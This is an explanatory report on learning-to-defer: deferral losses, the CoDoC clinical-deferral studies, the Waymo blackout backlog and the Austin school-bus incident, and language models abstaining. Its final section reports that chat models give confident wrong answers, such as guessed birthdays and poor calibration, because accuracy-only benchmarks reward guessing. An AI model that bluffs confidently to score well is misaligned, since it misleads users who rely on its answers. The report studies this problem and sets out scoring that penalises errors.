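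Joint training helped most when data were scarce. In one test, a simulated expert recognised five of ten kinds of object perfectly and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was 70.1% accurate, compared with 62.3% for the method that trains two separate models.

### Faults in the loss and later repairs

The loss can give impossible estimates of the expert's accuracy. At its minimum, p(defer) equals e / (1 + e), so the implied accuracy e is p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)). In the lesion example that is 0.44 / 0.56, or about 0.8, which is correct. But the model can output a p(defer) above one half, and at 0.6 the implied accuracy is 150%. The decision to defer may still be right, but a hospital could not use that figure to judge whether a specialist's time is worth the cost.

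In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) review attempts to fix this. One, from 2022, replaces the shared probabilities with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each class and each expert. Each expert's estimated accuracy then stays between 0 and 1, but the class probabilities may no longer add up to 1, which makes them harder to compare with that accuracy.

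Consistency also guarantees little for models that are too simple to represent the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag ran into this problem in a simulation with linear models like the one in their two-group example. Their standard loss did no better than training two separate models. It did better, by 6.4 percentage points on average, only after they changed it to ignore the correct class whenever the expert was right, so that the classifier could concentrate on the expert's mistakes. The changed loss loses the consistency guarantee. In 2023, Mozannar and other colleagues showed that consistent losses can miss a linear classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, and proposed a loss that finds such a pair. According to *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), researchers had by 2025 developed losses for several experts that are consistent and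 also guaranteed to find an error-free pair when one exists. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) also proves guarantees specific to the family of models in use.

Using several experts creates another problem, because the original loss adds a term for every expert who is right. An example that six of eight experts get right has seven times the usual influence on training. Such examples tend to be easy, so training concentrates on the cases where the choice of who decides matters least. A 2026 fix rewards only the correct expert who already has the highest score. It pushes down the scores of the other correct experts, and a specialist in rare cases can end up never chosen.

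Montreuil and colleagues separate the estimates instead. One set of outputs gives the class probabilities, and each expert has an independent output for the chance that the expert is right. In a test on photographs with 32 simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped, the system was 91.9% accurate, compared with 90.8% for a classifier with no experts. The accuracy of one earlier fix fell from 86.0% with eight experts to 78.3% with 32. The drawback of separating the estimates is that the experts' answers no longer influence the classifier's outputs directly. A model restricted to straight lines would again fit its line to all the data, as in Mozannar and Sontag's example.

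An expert's accuracy can also depend on the information supplied with the case. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose both an expert and a source of advice, such as retrieved passages for checking a factual claim. The system must choose before seeing the advice, so it weighs the expected drop in errors against the fee for the advice. An expert who is less accurate without advice can be the best choice if a cheap source helps them enough.

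Collecting every source for every training example would be expensive, so the method also learns from records with some advice missing. It picks one unaided expert as a reference and estimates how often an advised expert errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If those rates are 10% and 60%, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the advised expert's error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. The method still needs the unaided experts' answers on every record.

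Training data often lacks experts' answers because experts' time is expensive. Mozannar and Sontag simulated this with 50,000 images labeled only with the correct answer and 5,000 that also had a typical human annotator's answer. They trained a model on the smaller set to predict when the annotator would err, then used its predictions to fill in the larger set. The resulting system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.2% for the annotator alone and 95.1% for the method that trains two separate models. This approach assumes that the annotator makes the same kinds of error on both sets. The 2026 work on separate estimates still assumes that every training example has every expert's answer, and leaves missing answers to later research.

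### How CoDoC works

Hospitals usually cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy, and regulators may forbid changes to it. CoDoC does not change the diagnostic model or use the scan. It adds a rule for when to defer to a clinician, based only on the model's score. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, list the three things CoDoC needs from each past case to learn this rule: the model's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's interpretation, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease.

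*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how CoDoC learns from these records. It sorts past cases into four groups, by whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so, and estimates how common each model score is in each group. It uses these estimates to compare the model's performance with the clinician's at each score. The difference is the "advantage function", and CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever the clinician does better. A setting controls how much missed disease counts relative to false alarms.

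Suppose the model was right on 70 of 100 past cases with scores near 0.4, and clinicians were right on 85. If both kinds of error count equally, CoDoC defers new cases with similar scores to clinicians. If the model was right on 99 of 100 cases with scores near 0.05 and clinicians on 96, CoDoC accepts the model's answer. CoDoC can therefore learn to defer cases on which the model is fairly confident, as the clinic with the dark lesions should. But if pale and dark lesions had the same scores, CoDoC could not treat them differently.

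A small dataset may contain few or no cases at a particular score, so CoDoC spreads the influence of each past case over nearby scores. The threshold search that Leibig and colleagues used for breast screening lacks this smoothing. On a small dataset, many pairs of thresholds can perform equally well, so it is unclear which will work on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small one with 26 cancers to learn from.

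### Results on mammograms

The main test used old mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. This follow-up includes cancers that the original readers missed, which the simulation by Leibig and colleagues left out. In the British programme, two readers usually assess each mammogram, and another may settle disagreements. The table compares this double reading with the model alone and with two settings of CoDoC, which sends deferred cases to double reading.

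| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC cut false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without finding fewer cancers. The specificities in the table suggest a smaller reduction of about 20%, from about 990 false positives with double reading to about 790 with CoDoC. The number of readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7, which the study reports as a 66% reduction in clinicians' workload.

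When set to find more cancers, CoDoC would have detected about 14 more than double reading, but also raised about 250 more false alarms. Its specificity still counts as "non-inferior" because the study's statistical test allowed a drop of up to 5 points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how a screening programme weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary recall.

CoDoC also worked with another developer's model on American mammograms. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and reduced readings by 53%. That test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about 3 percentage points. An earlier abstract by the same team, *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023), reports 11% fewer false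 positives and 93% less work for clinicians in lung cancer screening.

All these results come from retrospective simulations, like the one by Leibig and colleagues. No clinician received a case from CoDoC, whereas radiologists in PRAIM and MASAI used AI with current patients. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". Google funded it and employed most of the researchers.

### When deferral cannot help

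The tuberculosis evaluation used chest X-rays of 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Staff at such centres use the X-ray to decide who needs a more expensive genetic test of their sputum. Programs from five companies had scored each image, and three radiologists had read the images independently. Dvijotham and colleagues used half the cases to train CoDoC and half to test it.

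For three of the five programs, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% compared with the program alone and kept sensitivity about the same. It used a radiologist's reading for about a quarter to a third of cases. CoDoC did not significantly improve the results of the other two programs, which were the most accurate.

The researchers then checked whether a better rule could have helped those two programs. They let CoDoC defer cases in up to ten separate ranges of scores and learn from the test cases themselves, which a normal evaluation would not allow. It still hardly improved on the programs alone, because at almost every score the program was at least as good as the radiologists. This check covers only rules based on the score, so a rule that examined the images might still find cases that radiologists read better.

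All five programs were more accurate than the radiologists overall, yet three benefited from deferring some cases to them. An expert who is worse on average can improve a system if the deferral rule can find the cases where that expert is better. A hospital can test whether deferral helps on its own records before paying radiologists to read deferred cases.

### New hospitals and unfamiliar inputs

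CoDoC relies on a given score meaning the same thing for new patients as for past ones. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC under distribution shift by applying a mammogram model to an American population it had not been trained on, where the model's accuracy fell. They trained CoDoC's deferral rule on about 8,800 local cases, including 139 cancers, and tested it on another 8,981. Compared with the local radiologists, the combined system raised sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2) without a significant loss of specificity, and needed 55% fewer readings. They report that as few as 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to outperform both the model and the radiologists.

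This is good evidence that a hospital can adapt the rule with little effort once it knows something has changed and has confirmed diagnoses to learn from. Until then, CoDoC could keep accepting scores that are no longer reliable, as in the earlier example of the hospital with a new scanner.

CoDoC also handles entirely new kinds of input poorly. Because it uses only the model's score, it treats a corrupted image that scores 0.05 like a scan of a clearly healthy patient. A radiologist would probably notice the corruption immediately, but even a rule that examined the images could not learn to defer on corrupted ones from past decisions that included none. Learning to defer is therefore a poor substitute for a separate check for out-of-distribution inputs.

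Smaller changes harmed CoDoC's performance less. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every British radiologist whose decisions were absent from its training data. It also deferred more mammograms from women over 70, for whom the model raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, although age was not among its inputs. Deferral recovered much of the lost specificity in that group but did not make the system better than the radiologist.

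Overall accuracy can hide uneven effects on different groups. Mozannar and Sontag trained systems to detect offensive tweets and compared how often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When the system used whichever of the two had the higher estimated confidence, the gap grew to 45 points.

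### When experts have limited time

The rule e(x) − c > q(x) treats each case separately and assumes that an expert is always available. If experts can take only a fixed number of cases, the system should defer those with the largest e(x) − q(x). This has the same effect as raising c until the number of deferred cases matches the experts' capacity. Suppose the doctor in the skin clinic can see only 50 patients. Deferring a dark lesion prevents 0.08 errors on average, so deferring 50 of them reduces the total from 30 to 26. Deferring 50 pale lesions instead, on which the model is less certain, would raise the total to 35.

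Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, limited the share of images that a model could defer to people when looking for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Within that limit, they searched for the range of model scores to defer that gave the highest accuracy. On past labels, the model was 97.2% accurate and an individual volunteer 96.1%, while a perfect choice between them for each image would have reached 99.4%. The researchers chose to defer 1% of images, which they estimated would take people at most about three hours a month, compared with 302 hours to check every image.

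A limit based on average demand can fail when many difficult cases arrive together. A broken scanner or an unusual event can make the model unreliable on a large share of its inputs at once. The system must then either keep cases it should defer or make them wait, as when Waymo's robotaxis sent a surge of requests for human help during a blackout in San Francisco. The available experts also change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that the standard method assumes a fixed pool, and develops a version that keeps learning as the pool changes.

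### How people perform on deferred cases

Nearly all these systems learn from decisions that people made before a model chose their cases. Bondi and colleagues tested whether people behave the same way once a model does. They showed 198 online participants 80 images that their system had deferred and asked whether each contained an animal. Each image came with a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, both, or neither.

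Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they learned only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image. Seeing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. The drop came from images the model had misjudged, on which participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than chance. The experiment included equal numbers of images that the model had judged correctly and incorrectly, so the prediction was no better than chance overall.

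Because only 1% of images are deferred, the difference between 58.4% and 61.9% changes overall accuracy by less than 0.04 percentage points. A difference like this could matter more in medicine, where the deferred cases may include a large share of the ill patients.

Accuracy near 60% also shows that a person's overall record can mislead, because the same images tend to be hard for people and models. In the experiment, participants who saw no prediction were right on 66% of the images the model had judged correctly, but on only about half of those it had misjudged. Konuk and colleagues also found that human readers make more errors as the AI becomes less certain, although below some level of certainty they still make fewer errors than the AI. They warn against judging a deferral system by its risk-coverage curve alone, because the curve ignores errors on deferred cases and so can make deferring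 everything look like the best policy.

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, obtained a more encouraging result with a system that did learn to predict how accurately people would classify each image. It compared this prediction with its own confidence and passed on the images that people were more likely to classify correctly. Participants were right about 84.5% of these images, while the model would have been right about 60%. Together, people and the model reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the model alone and 67.1% for people alone.

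The researchers attribute part of the participants' higher accuracy to greater confidence in their own abilities. But the people working alone saw a random selection of images, while the others saw images chosen because people tend to get them right. This selection could explain the whole difference between 67.1% and 84.5%. A further group classified the deferred images without knowing that an AI had selected them and scored 83.7%, almost the same as those who knew, so telling people about the deferral made no clear difference here, unlike in the Serengeti experiment. Bondi and colleagues had warned that their results might not carry over to other tasks or to people with more expertise.

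### Checking a system that is already in use

Once a system is running, its operators usually see only one outcome for each case. If a clinician decides a deferred case, the records may not show what would have happened had the model kept it. Comparing accuracy on deferred and kept cases doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups differ by design.

Palomba and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024), apply regression discontinuity, a method from economics. It compares cases with trigger scores just above and just below the threshold, which are nearly alike except that the expert decides one set and the model the other. Suppose the model is right in 80% of the cases that are barely kept, and the expert is right in 88% of those that are barely deferred. Deferral then appears to raise accuracy by 8 percentage points for cases near the threshold. Operators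 need the trigger scores and the correct answers, but they don't have to assign cases at random.

The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. If deferred patients also received an additional scan, for example, the 8 points would include the scan's effect. The estimate also applies only to cases near the threshold, so it doesn't cover those where the model is confident but wrong.

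## Waymo's requests for human help during the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused so many cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to request help at once that its staff fell behind. Some of the cars stood still until someone answered. Such delays can do harm because a stopped car may be holding up traffic at an intersection, whereas a deferred scan can wait in a worklist until a radiologist is free.

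### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the normal procedure, in which the driving software sends a question to a remote agent when it encounters something ambiguous. For example, if traffic cones stand in an odd pattern, the question may be which lane they close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The agent can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software then checks the suggestion against the sensor data and can delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits before taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter that path.

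In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo explained that agents do not watch particular cars. Each request goes to a free agent trained for that type of question, who then returns to a common pool. Agents answer within seconds on average. Cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, as an additional check, and they resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent replies. Agents cannot steer the cars, except with a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, which Waymo had never used outside training.

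When a Waymo car asks a human agent a question, the car still does the driving. In most situations it can keep going and may find the answer on its own. Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, states that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. A car that asks for this confirmation, however, stays where it is until an agent handles the request.

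### The afternoon of the blackout

The blackout followed a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when it affected about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of those in the city. Waymo says that the first traffic signals went dark at noon and that its cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for human confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

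Passengers and neighbours saw cars stopped with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of intersections. One passenger told Fortune (2025) that crowds were crossing the street in front of his car, which did not move. He spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support, gave up and walked home.

Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the filing, 829 cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. The county transportation authority counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve (SFCTA, 2026). Its summary of a March city hearing mentions "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as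 congestion, so the figures do not show how many resulted from slow answers to requests for help.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

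The agency concedes that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and it believes that busy staff left many incidents unrecorded. One of its cases also doesn't fit the backlog explanation. At 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before requests surged, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo that was in their way.

### Why the queue grew so fast

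If cars need help for unrelated reasons, a company can staff its help desk for the average number of requests plus a margin. In an example with invented numbers, 800 cars each send one request every 40 minutes on average, so staff receive about 20 requests a minute. In some minutes they receive 25 or 30, but more than 40 would be extremely rare. If each request takes 30 seconds, 20 agents can handle 40 a minute, which looks like ample capacity.

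During a blackout, every car may need help for the same reason. If each car reaches a dark signal every eight minutes and requests confirmation each time, 100 requests arrive every minute. The agents can still answer only 40 a minute, so the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give.

That calculation assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In a fleet of 800 cars, the rate would fall as the queue grew, because a waiting car does not reach another dark signal. The queue would level off at 480 cars, when the other 320 were sending 40 requests a minute, as many as the agents can clear. Three-fifths of the fleet would then be standing still, and each request would take 12 minutes.

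Fifty agents could have kept up with this surge, but 30 of them would have had little to do on other days. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Such a ratio, like any limit based on average workload, can work only if few cars need help at the same time. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars.

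The order in which agents answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, first written before Waymo had explained the failure, the legal scholar Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have mismanaged an overload of requests. Waymo's later account points to an overload. Smith also noticed that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend their time on a car that cannot move until the one in front of it does. At the hearing, Waymo described a new triage system for deciding which operational problems to handle first.

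During the surge, passengers also filled the support line and emergency dispatchers waited on the hotline, so the people who might have relieved the remote agents were busy too. A fallback for remote agents is of limited use if the same event overwhelms it.

### Fewer requests or better management

Waymo traced the backlog to the confirmation requests, which it had introduced "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. The requests had worked in smaller power cuts. Its main remedy is a software update that gives cars data on regional power cuts, so that they cross dark signals "more decisively" and send fewer requests. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

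Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure" in which Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He said the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the government should make companies keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both favour additional permit requirements for large fleets.

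The timeline supports Koopman on the delay. Waymo suspended service almost an hour after the surge, and in the invented example the queue comes close to its maximum within half an hour. But the city received the largest group of incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. After a suspension, the cars still have to drive to a depot or a parking space, often past more dark signals. A suspension would have to come before the queue forms to do much good, and the new alert could make that possible.

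Sending fewer requests saves time but gives up some protection against errors. Chow's rule weighs the expected harm of an error against the harm of referring the decision. Suppose a wrong decision to cross is 1,000 times as bad as a ten-second wait, and an agent would catch every such mistake. The car should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.1%. If the wait grows to 15 minutes and becomes proportionally worse, the threshold rises to 9%. A car with a 1% chance of error should therefore ask on a normal day but go ahead during the surge. However, a fleet that made 7,000 crossings at that 1% risk would get about 70 wrong, including some in front of a pedestrian or another car. Errors may also be more harmful in a blackout, when people are crossing dark streets without signals.

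Waymo's update raises the threshold and also gives the car information about regional power outages. When a car detects no light in a signal, the signal may be dead or something may be blocking the car's view of the lamp. If the whole district has lost power, a dead signal is much more likely, so the car can classify it with more confidence without human help. The regional information does not show whether the intersection is clear, and it could mislead a car once power has returned to some of the signals.

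There is no public data on how much protection the confirmations gave. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that the frequency of requests, and the share in which an agent's input changes the car's plan, were trade secrets. If agents almost always confirmed what the car already intended to do, dropping most of the requests would remove little protection. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published by Markey's office, all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

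### When the agent is wrong

Agents can introduce mistakes, although the example above assumed that they catch every one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo with nobody aboard stopped, as Texas law requires, for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

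Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That doubt seems justified when a car requests help because its own evidence is unclear, since it then has less basis for rejecting the answer than it has for rejecting a path that leads into a cyclist its sensors detect. The Austin car had already taken the safe action, and its request for help led it to abandon that action.

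The office also asks whether the agent held an American driving licence, since about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold licences from there. This agent was in Michigan, so a foreign licence is an unlikely explanation. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, asks whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination, which is a more useful test. By that test, a confirmation request is worthwhile only if agents prevent more harm than they and the delay cause.

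### What to do while waiting

A "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, such as being parked at the side of the road. Smith argues that the term needs a minimum standard. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help fits level 4 of the industry's scale of automation, at which the system handles its own failures without a person. Smith thinks level 3, which relies on a person to take over, is arguably the better label for a car that pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not.

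Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with staff. But at the dark signals, agents were still answering, though late, and the cars stayed where they were while they waited. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its safety requirements call for a truck to remain safe if an agent fails to respond for any reason. The truck would, for example, pull off the freeway. A taxi at the front of a line at an intersection has fewer options, because it may have to make the crossing it requested help with to reach a parking space.

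One way to prevent a queue of requests is to match the number of cars to the remote staff available. The robotaxi company Zoox reports that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff or makes fewer cars available. The blackout did not test this approach at Waymo's scale, because Zoox was running only a small, invitation-only service in San Francisco.

In April 2026, California adopted rules that set training and licensing standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. The state can also restrict a company's fleet size. The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but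 it does not apply to cars' requests for help.

Companies must also report "vehicle immobilizations". California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the term covers a car stopped in a traffic lane that someone has to retrieve or drive away. More than 96% of the long stops on 20 December would not count under that definition, because the cars eventually drove on. The utilities commission uses a separate measure that does cover those stops, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its regular reports of them. San Francisco has asked the commission to make the reports public.

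Waymo's cars have blocked San Francisco streets at least twice more. On the Fourth of July in 2026, some ran out of charge and obstructed traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, several caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had tracked that storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*), so it acted earlier than in the blackout. More agents or more decisive software cannot move a car with an empty battery or make deep water passable, so in such cases the company has to keep cars away from the affected streets or have enough crews to remove them.

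## Language models that decline questions they cannot answer

A language model can abstain by replying "I don't know". Abstaining needs no staff, so it cannot create a queue like Waymo's, but the model has to abstain on the right questions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

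Researchers call plausible, confident falsehoods hallucinations. To abstain instead of hallucinating, a system needs a score that is high when the model is guessing, which it can use to trigger abstention.

### Where a confidence score can come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which provides one confidence score without extra computation. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B" and gave that token a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9. Longer answers are harder to score. A model may divide its probability between "3 July" and "July 3rd", and its score then reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about the date. Some developers also withhold the probabilities, which is why Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) could not test OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini in *Probabilities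 of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*.

Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes only a few more tokens and works with any model, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer and may have little to do with the model's accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, collects such percentages. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that no model on its leaderboard at the time got even 30% of the questions right, and that most had calibration errors above 70%, meaning they were almost certain of answers that were mostly wrong.

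Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. DeepSeek's three different dates would have shown that it was guessing. The method misses any mistake that the model makes every time. Each repetition also takes about as much computation as the first answer, and the system needs a way to judge whether differently worded answers agree. Kalai and colleagues tested a version on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they were not. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of all questions to 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% and right ones from 49% to 42%.

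The last source is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a question). Developers train the probe on questions with known answers to predict whether the model will be right. A probe adds little computation, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers labelled right or wrong. Its predictions may fail on questions unlike those in that set. Developers can instead retrain the whole model to recognise questions beyond its knowledge, but Plaut and colleagues point out that this is expensive and could interfere with the model's other abilities.

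### Overconfident scores in the right order

Developers first train a "base model" to predict the next token in a large body of text, then turn it into a chatbot through further training, called post-training. The first stage encourages calibration, which means that the model's probabilities match how often the predicted text occurs. If a model gave a 90% probability to continuations that occurred only 70% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce its training loss. Post-training has other goals, such as making answers helpful, and may not preserve calibration.

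Plaut and colleagues tested 15 chat models, including GPT-4o, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model had to reply with a letter, so the researchers could use the probability of that single token as its confidence score. Most were badly overconfident, giving answers a probability above 0.95 even in groups of questions where they got only 60% right. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

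The same probabilities still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 15 models. GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.84, while Falcon 7B answered 29% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance. Mixtral 8x7B was one exception, with 69% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.60.

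Plaut and colleagues do not directly show that post-training caused the overconfidence, because they left out base models, many of which did not reply in the required format. They infer the effect by comparing their results with earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found good calibration in one family of base models. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues add support for that earlier finding in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They found that base models were also well calibrated on open-ended questions when confidence came from repeated sampling.

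A score can be badly calibrated and still rank answers well because post-training may inflate all the probabilities while leaving them in roughly the same order. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Token probability | Questions | Right answers | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| 0.98 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 18 | 60% |

The AUROC would be the same if the model's probabilities were 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, which would be perfectly calibrated. But miscalibration makes the threshold harder to choose. If an operator wants the model to answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right, a threshold of 0.75 on the token probability would let every answer through, including the group that is right only 60% of the time. A threshold of 0.97 would decline only that group, but the operator can find that threshold only by checking the model's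 answers to some labelled questions.

Plaut and colleagues found that 20 labelled questions were enough to set a threshold for abstaining, while 10 gave much worse results. They scored a right answer as 1 point, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −2, and chose the threshold that scored best on the 20 questions. On the remaining questions, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions and Llama 3.1 70B's from 42.5 to 52.0. GPT-4o's score rose only from 59.9 to 61.4 because it made fewer errors to begin with.

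A threshold found this way applies to one model and one kind of question. If a developer updates the model, 0.97 may correspond to a different accuracy, so the operator has to check the threshold again. Plaut and colleagues also warn that the method may not work as well on real users' requests, which rarely come with four answer options.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Even if a usable signal exists, models often guess. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, blame this on how developers score models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and model versions, so they tend to favour models that guess.

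The researchers reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer with factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can favour the less reliable one. These are their results on SimpleQA, as percentages of all questions, with a last column that subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

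| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |

o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Guessing added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

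The alternative is to subtract points for errors. Let c be the probability that the model's answer is right, and let t be the confidence above which it should answer. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. The term ct appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

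c > t.

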